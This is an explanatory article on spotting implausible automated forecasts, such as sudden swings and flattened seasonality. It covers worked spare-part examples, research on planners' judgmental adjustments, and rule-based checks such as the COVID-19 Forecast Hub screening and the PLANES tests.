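# Checking automated forecasts against domain knowledge: sudden swings and flattened seasonality

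## What makes an automated forecast implausible

An automated forecast is a software estimate of a future quantity, such as next week's sales of an item or tomorrow's hospital admissions. The software computes it from past data, without anyone working on the individual case. Retailers, electricity companies, hospitals and public health agencies rely on these forecasts and often need very large numbers of them. A retail chain may need forecasts for more than 20,000 items every day, for hundreds or thousands of stores, according to *Choice under uncertainty*, a chapter of the demand forecasting textbook by Kolassa, Rostami-Tabar and Siemsen (2023). No staff could read them all, so someone has to decide which ones need a person's attention.

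An automated forecast is implausible if it conflicts with what people already know about the series or the operation behind it. For example, it might show steady demand tripling for no reason or falling to almost nothing, or give the same number for July as for January for a product that sells mainly in summer. People can see the conflict as soon as the software produces the forecast, before the outcome is known.

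### The parts of a series and of a forecast

Forecasters describe a time series, which is a sequence of measurements at regular intervals, by its level, trend, seasonality and noise. For example, a spare part might sell 100 units a week on average, with weekly sales moving between 70 and 130 over the year. The level is the current average, leaving trend and seasonality aside, and here it is 100. A trend is a predictable rise or fall in the level, and this part has none. Seasonality is a pattern that repeats over a fixed cycle, such as a week or a year. The seasonal amplitude is how far the series rises and falls around its average within one cycle, which here is 30 units. Noise is whatever the other components leave unexplained.

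The seasonal amplitude can change with the level. *Time series components*, another chapter of the same textbook, distinguishes additive seasonality, which stays the same size when the level changes, from multiplicative seasonality, which changes in proportion to it. If sales of the part doubled to 200 a week, the yearly range would be 170 to 230 with additive seasonality and 140 to 260 with multiplicative seasonality. A forecast of 250 would fall within the expected range only if the seasonality were multiplicative.

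A forecast's origin is the last moment whose data it may use, and its horizon is how far ahead of the origin the forecast value lies. *A simple example* simulates 50 weeks of demand and forecasts weeks 51 to 60, so the origin is the end of week 50, and week 53 lies at a horizon of three weeks. The point forecast for week 51, a single number, is 2,752 units. The 80% prediction interval, a range that should contain the outcome with 80% probability, runs from 2,154 to 3,350. The interval widens at longer horizons because the level has had more time to move. The standard deviation of the error, a measure of its typical size, is about 467 units at one week and 489 at three. *Choice under uncertainty* warns that such intervals are often too narrow in practice, partly because the calculation tends to leave out the possibility that the model is wrong or that the environment changes.

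### From forecast to order

A forecast is different from the decision that follows it. In an example from *Why does forecasting fail?*, a healthcare provider forecasts that it will give 60,000 doses next month and decides to keep 70,000 in cold storage.

Ordering software uses a rule to turn a forecast into an order quantity. *Choice under uncertainty* illustrates the rule with a baker who expects to sell 500 bagels, with a standard deviation of 80. A bagel costs 10 cents to make and sells for $1.50, so each bagel too few loses $1.40 in margin and each bagel too many loses 10 cents. The baker should aim for a chance of meeting all demand equal to the loss from one bagel too few divided by the sum of the two losses, 1.40 / (1.40 + 0.10), or about 93%. If demand follows a bell curve, it stays below 618 with that probability, so the baker should make 618 bagels.

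Now suppose the software mistakenly forecasts 1,500 and leaves the standard deviation at 80. The same arithmetic gives 1,618 bagels, and no step compares the forecast with what the shop sold last week. Staffing decisions work the same way, since scheduling too many people leaves some idle and scheduling too few causes queues.

Because orders take time to arrive, a firm that relies on an absurd forecast commits itself to the mistake well before the forecast week begins. With a two-week lead time, the order in *A simple example* has to cover demand in week 53, and it must be about 3,260 units to have an 85% chance of doing so.

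In some organisations, a person can still change an automated order before it goes to the supplier. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, a study of 19,417 item–store combinations in five stores of a supermarket chain, found that managers consistently modified the automated system's advised orders. Elsewhere, purchasing is automatic. *The Forecast Critic* (Bhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which tests how well language models can inspect forecasts, describes systems that manage stock for millions of products. At that scale, a bad forecast can lead to a delivery without anyone having read the forecast.

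### Implausible versus inaccurate

Accuracy is how close a forecast came to the outcome, so forecasters can measure it only once they know the outcome. Plausibility is a judgement about the forecast based on what people know at the forecast origin. The two often go together, but an implausible forecast can turn out to be accurate and a plausible one inaccurate.

Air travel in 2020 is an extreme case in which an implausible forecast would have been right. According to the US Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Preliminary Air Traffic Data, April 2020* (2020), the large airlines carried 76.1 million passengers in April 2019. Traffic kept growing, and February 2020 was the 29th consecutive month of year-over-year growth. A forecaster in January who added 5% for growth would have predicted about 80 million passengers for April 2020, and no planner would have objected. The airlines carried 3.0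 million. A January forecast of 3 million would have looked like a software fault, because the lowest month in records going back to 1974 was 14.6 million.

Whether a forecast seems implausible depends on when it is judged. In mid-March, after a presidential order had restricted travel to the US from parts of Europe, a forecast of a collapse in passenger numbers would no longer have seemed outlandish.

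A forecast that was sound when it was made can also miss because people acted on it. *Why does forecasting fail?* gives the example of a pandemic forecast that shows patients outnumbering intensive care beds. A government may respond with a lockdown that keeps the beds from filling, and the forecast then scores badly against the outcome.

Faulty records can give an absurd forecast an excellent score. When a shop runs out of an item, it records zero sales however many customers ask for it, so its sales no longer measure demand. *Know your time series* points out that if a company tests its forecasts on a period when the item was out of stock, any forecast close to zero will look very good. The chapter describes this as a way to end up with "models that drive us out of business".

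A flag on an implausible forecast is therefore a reason to look at it, but usually doesn't prove it wrong. Nagraj, Benefield and colleagues (2025) write that large, unexpected jumps do occur in epidemics. The jump check in *PLANES*, their method for checking infectious disease forecasts and surveillance data, draws attention to the most extreme ones.

### What an average hides

Accuracy scores come too late to stop a particular bad order, but one might hope that they at least show whether the system as a whole deserves trust. For rare, large faults they do this poorly. Suppose that a company forecasts 10,000 items, each of which sells 100 units a week. The ordinary forecast misses by 10 units. For 20 of the items, however, the system forecasts 300 and misses by 200. The average error is then

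(9,980 × 10 + 20 × 200) / 10,000 = 10.38 units.

Without the 20 absurd forecasts, the average error would be 10 units. A rival system that misses by 10.5 units on every item would lose the comparison, even though the winning system's forecasts would lead the company to order 4,000 units that nobody wants. The absurd forecasts do not change the median error. They raise the root mean squared error, which gives large errors more weight, from 10 to about 13.4, a noticeable increase. But this measure does not identify the 20 items, and the company can calculate it only after placing the orders.

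Bhan and colleagues describe the same gap in practice, where models with strong average results on past data sometimes produce individual forecasts with obvious errors. Corrupted inputs and deployment mistakes can cause further errors that a test on clean past data would not reveal. Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026), in *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing*, go further and argue that average error is the wrong measure because the small share of worst failures is what matters in use. One of their cases is Winter Storm Uri, which struck Texas in February 2021. Electricity load models that had shown low error in testing were exposed to record heating demand, frozen generating equipment and sensor outages at the same time.

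The argument about averages is convincing, but the storm is a different kind of failure from the 20 absurd forecasts. A forecast of ordinary February load, made early enough, would have looked reasonable and passed any plausibility check. The 20 forecasts of 300 are easier to catch because they look wrong before the outcome is known.

### Four kinds of domain knowledge

Physical and capacity limits are the most reliable standard for judging a forecast implausible. A shop cannot sell fewer than zero units, and an airline cannot carry more passengers than it has seats. Only when a forecast breaks such a limit does its implausibility prove it wrong. The planner still has to know what the series measures. A store's stock caps its sales of an item but not the demand for it, so a demand forecast above the stock on hand may be sensible.

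A looser standard is the normal range of the history, meaning how high and low the series usually goes and how fast it changes from week to week. Nagraj and colleagues build their method on this range, using past observations as the baseline for each location, provided the user considers them trustworthy. A history full of recording errors makes a poor standard. Even a clean history contains only what has happened so far, and in January 2020 it would have made a correct forecast look implausible.

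A forecast can be inside the normal range and still be wrong for its date. The spare part sometimes sells 130 units, but a forecast of 130 for the quietest week of its year is worth checking. Daily and weekly series may follow weekdays, paydays, billing cycles and the ends of months, according to *Time series components*, and admissions to an emergency department vary with the hour of the day and the day of the year. If Easter was in April last year and is in March this year, a March forecast far above last March's sales may be correct.

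Finally, the planner knows of events that the past data may not reflect, such as a promotion, a price change, a lost customer, or a new software release that will bring many calls to a support centre. Katrandjian (2011), in *Hurricane Irene*, reported for ABC News that Walmart had learned from past hurricanes that strawberry Pop-Tarts are among the foods people buy most, especially after storms. A steep rise in the forecast for toaster pastries would look wrong to anyone who did not know a storm was coming. However, *Why does forecasting fail?* warns that a planner who raises a forecast for a coming promotion may count the promotion twice if the system or a colleague has already allowed for it.

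### Three forecasts for one spare part

The hypothetical spare part from earlier averages 100 units a week and moves between 70 and 130 over the year. Suppose the software produces three forecasts for it, each in different circumstances.

Forecast A predicts sales of 300 units next week, just after a single bulk order of 500. An experienced planner would object that 300 is more than twice what the part sells in its best weeks, and that one large order is little evidence of what other customers will buy. The planner might still call the customer before overruling the forecast, because if the customer intends to take 500 units every week from now on, 300 is too low.

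Forecast B is 6, after four weeks of zero sales in a stockout. The planner would object that the shelf was empty and that the customers had not gone away. Some may even have waited, so the first week back in stock could be busier than usual. A forecast of 6 would make sense if the machines that use the part had been scrapped, but the planner knows of no such change. Unlike A, B would also seem to be confirmed if the company ordered according to it, because there would be almost nothing to sell and sales would stay low.

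Forecast C is 100 units for every week of the coming year. The planner would object to its flat shape, because the part has a busy season and a quiet one. Each weekly value is plausible on its own, since 100 is the middle of the normal range, and the yearly total of 5,200 units is about right. But a company that orders 100 units every week will be 30 units a week short at the peak and accumulate 30 extra units a week at the low point. If the yearly pattern is a sine wave, C's average error is about 19 units a week (30 × 2/π), which understates the shortage at the peak.

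The objection to C needs more care than the other two, because a flat forecast is often correct. The simulated demand in *A simple example* has neither trend nor seasonality, and its point forecast is 2,752 for all ten weeks, although the history jumps up and down. Those jumps are noise, which a good forecast filters out, but many people expect a forecast to resemble the past. People also tend to see patterns where there are none. The planner's objection to C therefore holds only if the rise and fall is a real season, with the peak returning at about the same time each year.

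The planner can raise any of the three objections without knowing how the software arrived at its number. The planner can hold back the purchase whether the 300 came from the bulk order or from a fault in the program.

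## How well experts spot and correct bad forecasts

A planner who finds a forecast of 300 spare parts absurd still has to decide what number should replace it. Many companies hold regular reviews where planners can change the software's original forecast, called the system forecast, before anyone orders from it. Researchers call these changes adjustments and have compared adjusted forecasts with the originals in a range of companies. Adjustments help most when planners cut a forecast sharply or have information that the software lacks. Many other adjustments make no difference or make the forecast worse.

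### What happens in a review

*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) reports broadly the same forecasting routine at the four companies observed. At the start of a month or week, software computes a system forecast for every item, typically with a form of exponential smoothing, which averages past sales and gives recent periods more weight. Staff from forecasting, marketing, production and sales then meet to discuss the forecasts, the sales history and what they know about promotions, the weather, stock and customers. The software may highlight items whose last forecast was far off. For each item, the staff either accept the system forecast as final or agree on another number.

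In such a meeting, Forecast A from the spare-part example would appear as 300 units beside a sales graph with a single spike of 500. Someone from sales might explain that one customer had stocked up and would not buy again for a year. The group would then cut the forecast to about 100.

Reviewing forecasts takes a lot of time. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) describes the same four companies. One, a pharmaceutical company, held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of managers' time. Another, a retailer, had four forecasters for more than 26,000 forecasts a week. At ten seconds per forecast, each forecaster would need about 18 hours to check a quarter of the list once. A consultant also told Fildes and Goodwin that people in review meetings change more of the early forecasts and accept the later ones with little scrutiny as they tire. That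 is only an anecdote, but if it holds generally, reviewers are more likely to miss an absurd forecast near the end of the list.

The data from these reviews usually include only the system forecast, the final forecast and actual sales for each item and period. Studies of adjustments therefore measure the detection of implausible values only indirectly. One planner may cut a forecast from 300 to 100 because it is absurd, and another may raise one from 100 to 130 for a promotion, but the data record both as adjustments, without a reason. An absurd forecast that a planner overlooks is recorded in the same way as the thousands of sound forecasts that nobody changed. Researchers cannot calculate from such data what share of implausible forecasts planners catch or how often they object to reasonable ones, but they can calculate whether the final forecasts were closer to actual sales than the system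 forecasts were.

### Which adjustments improve accuracy

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, made this comparison for more than 60,000 forecasts from the four companies. In three of the companies, adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, while small ones often made the forecast worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones. Planners also got the direction wrong more often when they adjusted upwards, raising forecasts that were already too high.

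The companies differed greatly in how often they adjusted forecasts. According to the 2006 working paper, planners adjusted 63% of the forecasts at the pharmaceutical company, 92% at a food manufacturer and 61% at a maker of household products, all of which forecast monthly. The retailer, which forecast weekly, adjusted 14% in one product group and 8% in another. The food manufacturer's planners adjusted so many forecasts that they were clearly not just picking out the implausible ones.

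The working paper also shows how the errors changed, as a percentage of actual sales. The means leave out some extreme values.

| Forecasts | Number | Mean error, system forecast | Mean error, final forecast | Median error, system forecast | Median error, final forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
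| Manufacturers, unchanged | 3,174 | 60.5% | 60.5% | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| Retailer, raised | 3,049 | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, lowered | 2,409 | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |
| Retailer, unchanged | 50,427 | 19.3% | 19.3% | 13.5% | 13.5% |

When the manufacturers' planners raised forecasts, the median error fell slightly, but the mean error rose by more than ten percentage points because a minority of very large overestimates outweighed modest improvements elsewhere. Across all 7,405 forecasts the planners adjusted, lowering forecasts reduced the mean error by about 9.3 points and raising them increased it by 5.7. The net reduction is the 3.6 points that Fildes and Goodwin report for the three manufacturers.

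Part of the gap between cuts and increases comes from how percentage errors work. If the forecast is 300 and sales are 100, the error is 200%, but if the forecast is 100 and sales are 300, it is 67%. Raising a forecast therefore risks a larger percentage error. But planners also chose the wrong direction more often when they raised forecasts, and that measure does not depend on the size of the error. At the manufacturers, 34% of increases and 28% of cuts went the wrong way. At the retailer, 51% of increases and 21% of cuts did.

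Larger adjustments were also more likely to go in the right direction. Fildes and colleagues split the adjustments at the median size. Among the manufacturers' increases, 55% of the smaller ones went in the right direction, little better than chance, compared with 74% of the larger ones. For cuts, the figures were 63% for the smaller ones and 79% for the larger ones.

Fildes and Goodwin attribute the difference to planners' caution about large adjustments. Senior managers may notice if one goes wrong, so planners tend to make one only if they have a good reason. They thought forecasters made some of the small adjustments to show that they were still doing their job. They blame the poor record of the increases on optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encourage when they talk about a coming promotion.

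The retailer's increases look terrible in the table, partly because of what the forecasters were estimating. Fildes and Goodwin found that it was often how much stock the shops needed to avoid running out, rather than the most likely sales. If the system forecast was 500, they might enter 550 to cover all but the most extreme demand. Comparing 550 with actual sales is an unfair test of their accuracy. Calling the number a forecast was still bad practice, because other managers could take it for expected sales. According to *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting*, by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, people in a laboratory experiment also overestimated sales because they did not keep a sales forecast separate from a plan for meeting demand. The experiment is from *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, by Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov.

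### What the four companies' data leave out

Of the adjustments in these data, the large cuts are the most similar to correcting an upward swing such as Forecast A, and they have the best record. The data contain much less evidence about collapses. Fildes and colleagues removed every case in which the system forecast or the final forecast was zero, because they thought the company had probably withdrawn the item. They also removed cases with system forecasts or sales below ten units, which would have excluded Forecast B, the forecast of 6 units that followed a stockout. Correcting Forecast B would take a large upward adjustment. Planners generally had trouble with upward adjustments, but that may or may not apply when everyone knows the shelf was empty.

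Flattened seasonality is also missing because the researchers analysed only forecasts for the next period, and one period is not enough to show that a forecast such as C is flat.

Planners seem to miss some bad forecasts. At the manufacturers, the forecasts they left unchanged had a median error of 13.6%, lower than the median for those they adjusted, so they were mostly right to leave them alone. But the mean error was 60.5%, so some of the unchanged forecasts were wildly wrong. Repeating the previous month's sales would have lowered the mean to 37.5%, though it would have raised the median to 22.2%. Fildes and colleagues suggest that in a limited number of cases planners failed to act on a clear warning in the latest sales figure. Some of the large errors must also have come from drops in sales that nobody could have foreseen, and the data do not separate these from the missed warnings.

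### Planners and AI forecasts

The software in those four companies was simple and usually did not account for promotions or heatwaves. Many newer systems do, which leaves planners less to add. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022), in *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, studied 30 million AI forecasts from 2019 at a large European grocery retailer, each for one item in one store on one day. Planners made large increases more often than large cuts, but the increases were often inaccurate and the cuts generally more accurate. On average, the planners' adjustments did not improve accuracy.

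KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI* summarizes a study that began at the university as a doctoral project. In the study, planners adjusted about 5% of the forecasts, or roughly 1.5 million, and only half of these adjustments improved the forecast. Planners tended to overcompensate for the weather or a discount that the system had already allowed for. *Why does forecasting fail?* also warns about double counting promotions in this way. When planners knew something that the system could not, such as a local event or a competitor's plans, their chance of improving the forecast rose to more than 70%.

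Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) found similar results in a broader comparison, *Forecast value added in demand planning*. They reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the items. There was little evidence that planners made good use of information the algorithm lacked. Instead, they seemed to respond to cues that were irrelevant or of little use for predicting demand. In *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, a talk on the same data, Fildes and Goodwin (2024) say that a large error in the previous forecast can prompt an adjustment. Such an error is a reasonable cue if it reveals a lasting fault, but a sound forecast can also miss badly in one month.

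All of these studies share a weakness, because planners choose which forecasts to adjust. If they pick the hard cases, their results will look worse than they would on an ordinary sample. Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, avoided this by deciding at random where experts could intervene. They worked with a consumer goods company that supplies one of China's largest online retailers. The company's software forecast weekly demand for 1,888 items with a neural network and a standard statistical model. For 873 items, the software ran alone. For 746, experts could intervene in the two main steps, where the software works out shares of demand and where it balances the supplier's forecast against the customer's. For the other 269, experts took part in all six steps, from checking the product codes to releasing the result. The 15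 experts each had more than four years' experience and did not know the purpose of the experiment.

The table shows the average error relative to actual demand, where lower is better. New items had been on the market for less than six months.

| Items and horizon | Software alone | Experts in two steps | Experts in all six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, 2 weeks | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.99 |
| New, 13 weeks | 1.05 | 0.92 | 2.23 |
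| Established, 2 weeks | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Established, 13 weeks | 1.59 | 1.35 | 0.78 |

Full expert involvement halved the forecast error for established items at 13 weeks and more than doubled it for new ones at either horizon. Revilla and colleagues argue that experts can compare the forecast for an established item with its long history, which helps them recognise a real departure. For a new item, they have only a few weeks of noisy data and read too much into it.

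The results for new items are somewhat uncertain. About 27% of all items were new, so the group with full expert involvement probably contained only about 70 of them. The researchers also evaluated only the last of the 50 weeks, in April 2020, when the pandemic had made past sales a poor guide for both the software and the experts.

### Accuracy and profit

A less accurate forecast can earn more money. Suppose the baker from the previous section has customers for 600 bagels and makes exactly the number forecast. A forecast of 500 is off by 100 and costs $140 in lost margin. A forecast of 750 is off by 150 and costs $15 in unsold bagels. In an accuracy study, a change from 500 to 750 would count as a mistake.

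Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, measured profit directly in a field experiment at a car parts chain. The chain's inventory algorithm takes a demand forecast as its input. Merchants, who manage the chain's product lines, could override that forecast for some items but not for others. Overrides raised profit by 4.92% on average.

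This result can be reconciled with the grocery study because most of the gain came from a small share of the items. The web appendix by Kesavan and colleagues covers 17,476 items and 24 merchants. The tenth of the items with the highest gross margins accounted for about 66% of the total benefit, and the top fifth for 97%. Overrides reduced profit on a band of low-margin items. An average over items gives a cheap gasket as much weight as an expensive part that sells well, so a study that counted only how many forecasts improved could easily have missed the gain.

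Accuracy and profit also moved separately. For parts from large suppliers, the merchants raised profit without a clear improvement in accuracy.

The other difference lies in who held which information. The appendix sets out when a planner's knowledge is good enough to improve a forecast. Let ε be the system's error, meaning its forecast minus actual demand, and let η be the amount that the planner adds to the forecast. The error of the final forecast is then ε + η, and its variance, a measure of how widely the errors scatter, is

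var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η).

The covariance, cov(ε, η), is negative if the planner tends to cut forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. If the planner's changes are unrelated to the system's errors, the covariance is zero and the changes only add var(η) to the scatter. The final forecast becomes less scattered only if cov(ε, η) is below −½ var(η). A planner with some real knowledge can therefore still make the forecasts worse, because every human adjustment also adds noise, which the knowledge has to outweigh.

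The car-parts merchants' changes met this condition. The changes themselves added 2,361 to the variance, but the covariance was −2,065, so overall the variance fell by 2 × 2,065 − 2,361, or about 1,770. The improvement came mostly from products in their growth stage, for which the algorithm had little history. For these products, the mean squared error was 5.98 without the merchants' changes and 2.35 with them. For established products, it was about 2.25 with or without the changes.

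That contradicts Revilla and colleagues, whose experts did worst on new products. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, which uses data from a large retailer, supports the merchants' results. It reports that managers improved forecasts when historical data were limited or uncertainty was high, but made them worse when they gave in to pressure from stakeholders. Differences in information may again explain the disagreement. The software in the Chinese experiment already received the customer's own demand signals and the promotion schedule, so its experts may have had little private knowledge of a new product to add. Neither experiment recorded what each person knew, so this explanation remains a guess.

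An earlier experiment at a car-parts retailer had a worse outcome. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, found that managers significantly reduced profit when they overrode a data-driven tool's decisions, although they did better than the tool for products in the growth stage. In the 2025 experiment, the merchants changed only the forecast, and the algorithm still calculated how much to stock. It may be wiser to let people correct the demand forecast than the stock calculation, but two experiments are not enough to establish that.

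The merchants overrode about four in five of the established items, by 13% to 17% on average. Changes this frequent and moderate look more like fine-tuning, so the profit gain also does not show that the merchants were good at catching absurd forecasts.

### Patterns in noise

Sceptics of expert review doubt that people can tell a faulty forecast from a surprising one. Planners look at a jagged sales graph and find explanations for its movements. Fildes and Goodwin give the example of a planner who explains a rise in sales by customers stocking up before a price increase. When it turns out that customers did not stock up before the previous year's increase, the planner explains that too. A statistical forecast that treats both movements as chance looks dull by comparison, so the planner changes it.

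Laboratory experiments support the sceptics. In work by O'Connor and colleagues (1993), cited by Fildes and colleagues, people saw false patterns in random variation and made forecasts worse as a result. Lim and O'Connor (1995) found that people kept adjusting even when a display showed that their adjustments were reducing accuracy and costing them money. Planners in the four companies often mistook the change between the last two periods for the trend. After the manufacturers' planners adjusted a forecast in the wrong direction, 33% of their adjustments in the next period were also in the wrong direction, so they had not simply expected the right event a month too early.

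The same habits can make a planner reject a surprising forecast that is correct, as a forecast of the 2020 collapse in air travel would have been. A good system may double its forecast for ice cream sales when a discount coincides with a hot weekend. The jump looks like Forecast A to a planner who doesn't know that the system uses weather reports.

A second reviewer does not necessarily help. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Lee (2025) ran experiments in which a supervisor chose between an AI forecast and a planner's revision of it. Supervisors were too optimistic about the revisions, even when they were told how likely revisions were to improve a forecast.

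Defenders of expert review reply that planners should intervene much less often, and only when a forecast is grossly wrong or when they have information that the system lacks. Under this policy, a planner would cut Forecast A and raise Forecast B, but would leave a forecast of 115 alone even if 105 felt more natural. In *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026), John Aloysius takes the stricter view that people should step in only when they know of a special event that the forecast does not account for, such as a strike at a supplier or a competitor's supply problems.

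There is good evidence for intervening on private information, including the grocery planners' success rate of more than 70%, against 50% overall, and the merchants' results with growth products. But planners have trouble recognising when their information is private. In three experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), summarised in the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, people tended to take a fixed weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's. Someone who always gives the two equal weight will turn a system forecast of 100 and a personal guess of 200 into 150, whether the guess comes from a signed order or a hunch. That relies too much on the algorithm when there is an order and too little when there is only a hunch. Telling people which inputs the algorithm used helped.

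Companies can also correct for planners' poor adjustments afterwards. Fildes and colleagues found that a statistical correction for bias improved the planners' adjusted forecasts. In *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen (2023) had an algorithm learn how much weight to give human judgement, which produced more accurate forecasts than letting people adjust the number freely. Neither method would help much with a single absurd forecast, because both learn from patterns in planners' behaviour.

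The case for intervening on gross errors is plausible, but it rests mainly on the finding that large adjustments do better than small ones. It also assumes that planners judge consistently which errors are gross, which McKinley and colleagues have reason to doubt. They ran two laboratory experiments and analysed about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI system. In all three, people made larger corrections when the forecasts had performed badly, and they reacted more strongly if the forecasts came from AI. They also made smaller adjustments as a system improved, so they were responding to real differences in quality. Aloysius attributes the stronger reaction to disappointment, because people expect more of AI.

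It is less clear whether the label matters when performance is good. In the laboratory, McKinley, Brau and Aloysius found no significant effect of the label apart from performance, but at the retailer, users adjusted the AI forecasts significantly more. The laboratory result is the cleaner test, because the label and the system behind it changed together at the retailer, and people may adjust forecasts from any unfamiliar system more. In both places, people were reacting to a poor track record. The experiments do not show whether the AI label also makes people more suspicious of a forecast that looks wrong before the outcome is known.

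### Choosing between forecasts by eye

*Judgmental selection of forecasting models* (Petropoulos, Kourentzes and colleagues, 2018) comes closer to testing whether people can recognise a bad forecast in advance. Almost 700 participants, some of them professional forecasters, looked at sales histories and the forecasts different models produced from them. Some participants chose among four models, which differed in whether they included a trend or seasonality. Others decided whether the history had a trend and whether it was seasonal, and their answers determined the model. The researchers compared the choices with those of a standard algorithm, which scores each model on how well it fits past data and penalises complexity.

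People did about as well as the algorithm overall, or better, and they more often avoided the worst of the four models. Petropoulos and colleagues had expected people to ignore the fit and consider whether the forecast looked plausible for the series. The algorithm evaluates models only on past data, so it can choose one that fits well but produces an absurd forecast for next year.

This is encouraging for forecasts like C, because a planner who knows that a part sells mainly in winter can insist on a seasonal model even if the algorithm finds no season in a short or noisy history. The planner can also be wrong about the season, and Fildes and Goodwin describe companies that sometimes gave their software only the last six months of data, too little to show a yearly pattern.

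Even this experiment does not give a detection rate. The participants had to pick a model each time, so they could not reject all four, and the worst of four sensible models may still give a reasonable forecast. Bhan and colleagues asked people to judge forecasts more directly, as a benchmark for their language models. Still, the model-picking experiment suggests that looking at a forecast next to its history is useful even without private information. In *Forecast Selection and Representativeness* (2023), Petropoulos and Siemsen automated this comparison by having a computer choose models by how closely their forecasts resembled the history. They found on numerous series that this could improve accuracy.

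## Turning domain knowledge into automatic checks

A retailer with 26,000 forecasts a week has too many for planners to check each one against its sales graph. It can turn some of what they know into rules that software applies to every forecast before anyone places an order. For the spare part that sells 70 to 130 units a week, one rule might reject negative forecasts and another might flag any forecast above 150.

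Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, asked how organisations notice faults in models they already use. They held seven focus groups with 37 participants at six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. In two of the groups, participants had written domain knowledge down as explicit rules. One rule required a customer's age to be between 0 and 120. Another team knew its model should give a positive answer in about 5% of cases, so it treated a jump to 20% as a clear sign of a problem with the population or the model.

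In five of the sessions, much of this knowledge existed only in people's heads. Teams learned of wrong outputs when a colleague noticed them, sometimes through "an angry phone call". Even the team with the 5% rule described its colleagues as its monitoring tool. The study covers machine learning in general and relies on what people said they did, since the researchers did not inspect dashboards or alert settings. Still, complaints are a poor way to catch a bad demand forecast, because the supplier may have the order before anyone complains.

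Writing a rule down also forces people to agree on what counts as correct. In the focus groups, data scientists judged predictions against how often the event occurs, while business staff wanted the number of resulting actions to match their targets. The retailer's forecasters in the previous section, who entered the stock they wanted instead of the sales they expected, would probably have had a similar disagreement with their colleagues.

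### Limits on what is possible

The easiest rules to write are limits that no outcome can cross. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts of deaths from 67 outside teams between July 2020 and December 2021, according to *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia’s pandemic response*. *Interval forecasts of weekly incident and cumulative COVID-19 mortality* describes how the Hub screened these forecasts before combining them. The Hub excluded incomplete submissions and any forecast of cumulative deaths that exceeded the population of the place or fell over time. Because health departments sometimes revise their counts, it allowed a drop of up to 10% in the forecast for one week ahead. Until late July 2020, someone also compared the forecasts with actual deaths by eye and removed outliers.

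The population limit is still in use. hubValidations, which checks submissions to forecast hubs, documents a version of it in *Check that predicted values per location are less than total location population*. *AION* (2026), a framework for AI agents that work with time series, applies similar rules before it accepts a forecast. It checks the start and end dates and the number of steps, and looks for missing values, duplicate rows, invalid signs and impossible magnitudes.

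Limits of this kind almost never cause false alarms, but they miss most implausible forecasts. If customers own 2,000 machines that use the spare part and each machine takes one, weekly demand above 2,000 is close to impossible. Forecast A (300 units after a bulk order), Forecast B (6 units after a stockout) and Forecast C (100 units every week of the year) all pass. A rule that catches them needs a narrower definition of normal, which usually comes from the history of the series.

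### Seven tests for epidemic forecasts

Nagraj and colleagues built PLANES from seven tests. Each test compares the forecast with the location's past observations (the baseline) and either raises a flag or does not. By default, the PLANES score is the number of flags, though users can give some tests more weight. The examples in the table come from *PLANES Components*, a guide to rplanes, the free software that runs the tests. Most use weekly flu admissions in a state where the last recorded value was 19.

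| Test | When it raises a flag | Example that raises a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | A step from one value to the next is larger than any step in the baseline | Forecast of 100 after 19, when the largest past step was 21 |
| Cover | The prediction interval for the first week leaves out the last observed value | Interval from 58 to 62, last value 19 |
| Taper | The prediction interval narrows at longer horizons | Widths of 40, 30, 20 and 10 |
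| Repeat | A value occurs more times in a row than any value did in the baseline | 55 four times, when the longest past run was two |
| Trend | The slope changes significantly within the forecast or at the last observed value | 25, 50, 100, 200 |
| Shape | The pattern of rises and falls has no match in the baseline | 60, 60, 60, 10 |
| Zero | The forecast contains a zero and the baseline has none | 31, 30, 31, 0 |

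The difference and zero tests are the most direct checks for sudden swings. Both depend entirely on extreme values in the baseline. If the baseline has a single large step, equally large steps in every later forecast will pass the difference test, and if it has a single zero, any number of forecast zeros will pass the zero test.

Cover and taper check the prediction interval. A one-week-ahead interval that excludes last week's value suggests a badly calibrated model. An interval that narrows as the horizon lengthens implies more certainty about next month than about next week, which is rarely sensible. The repeat test came from the 2022–23 flu season, when forecasters noticed that one state had reported exactly the same number of admissions for more than seven days in a row.

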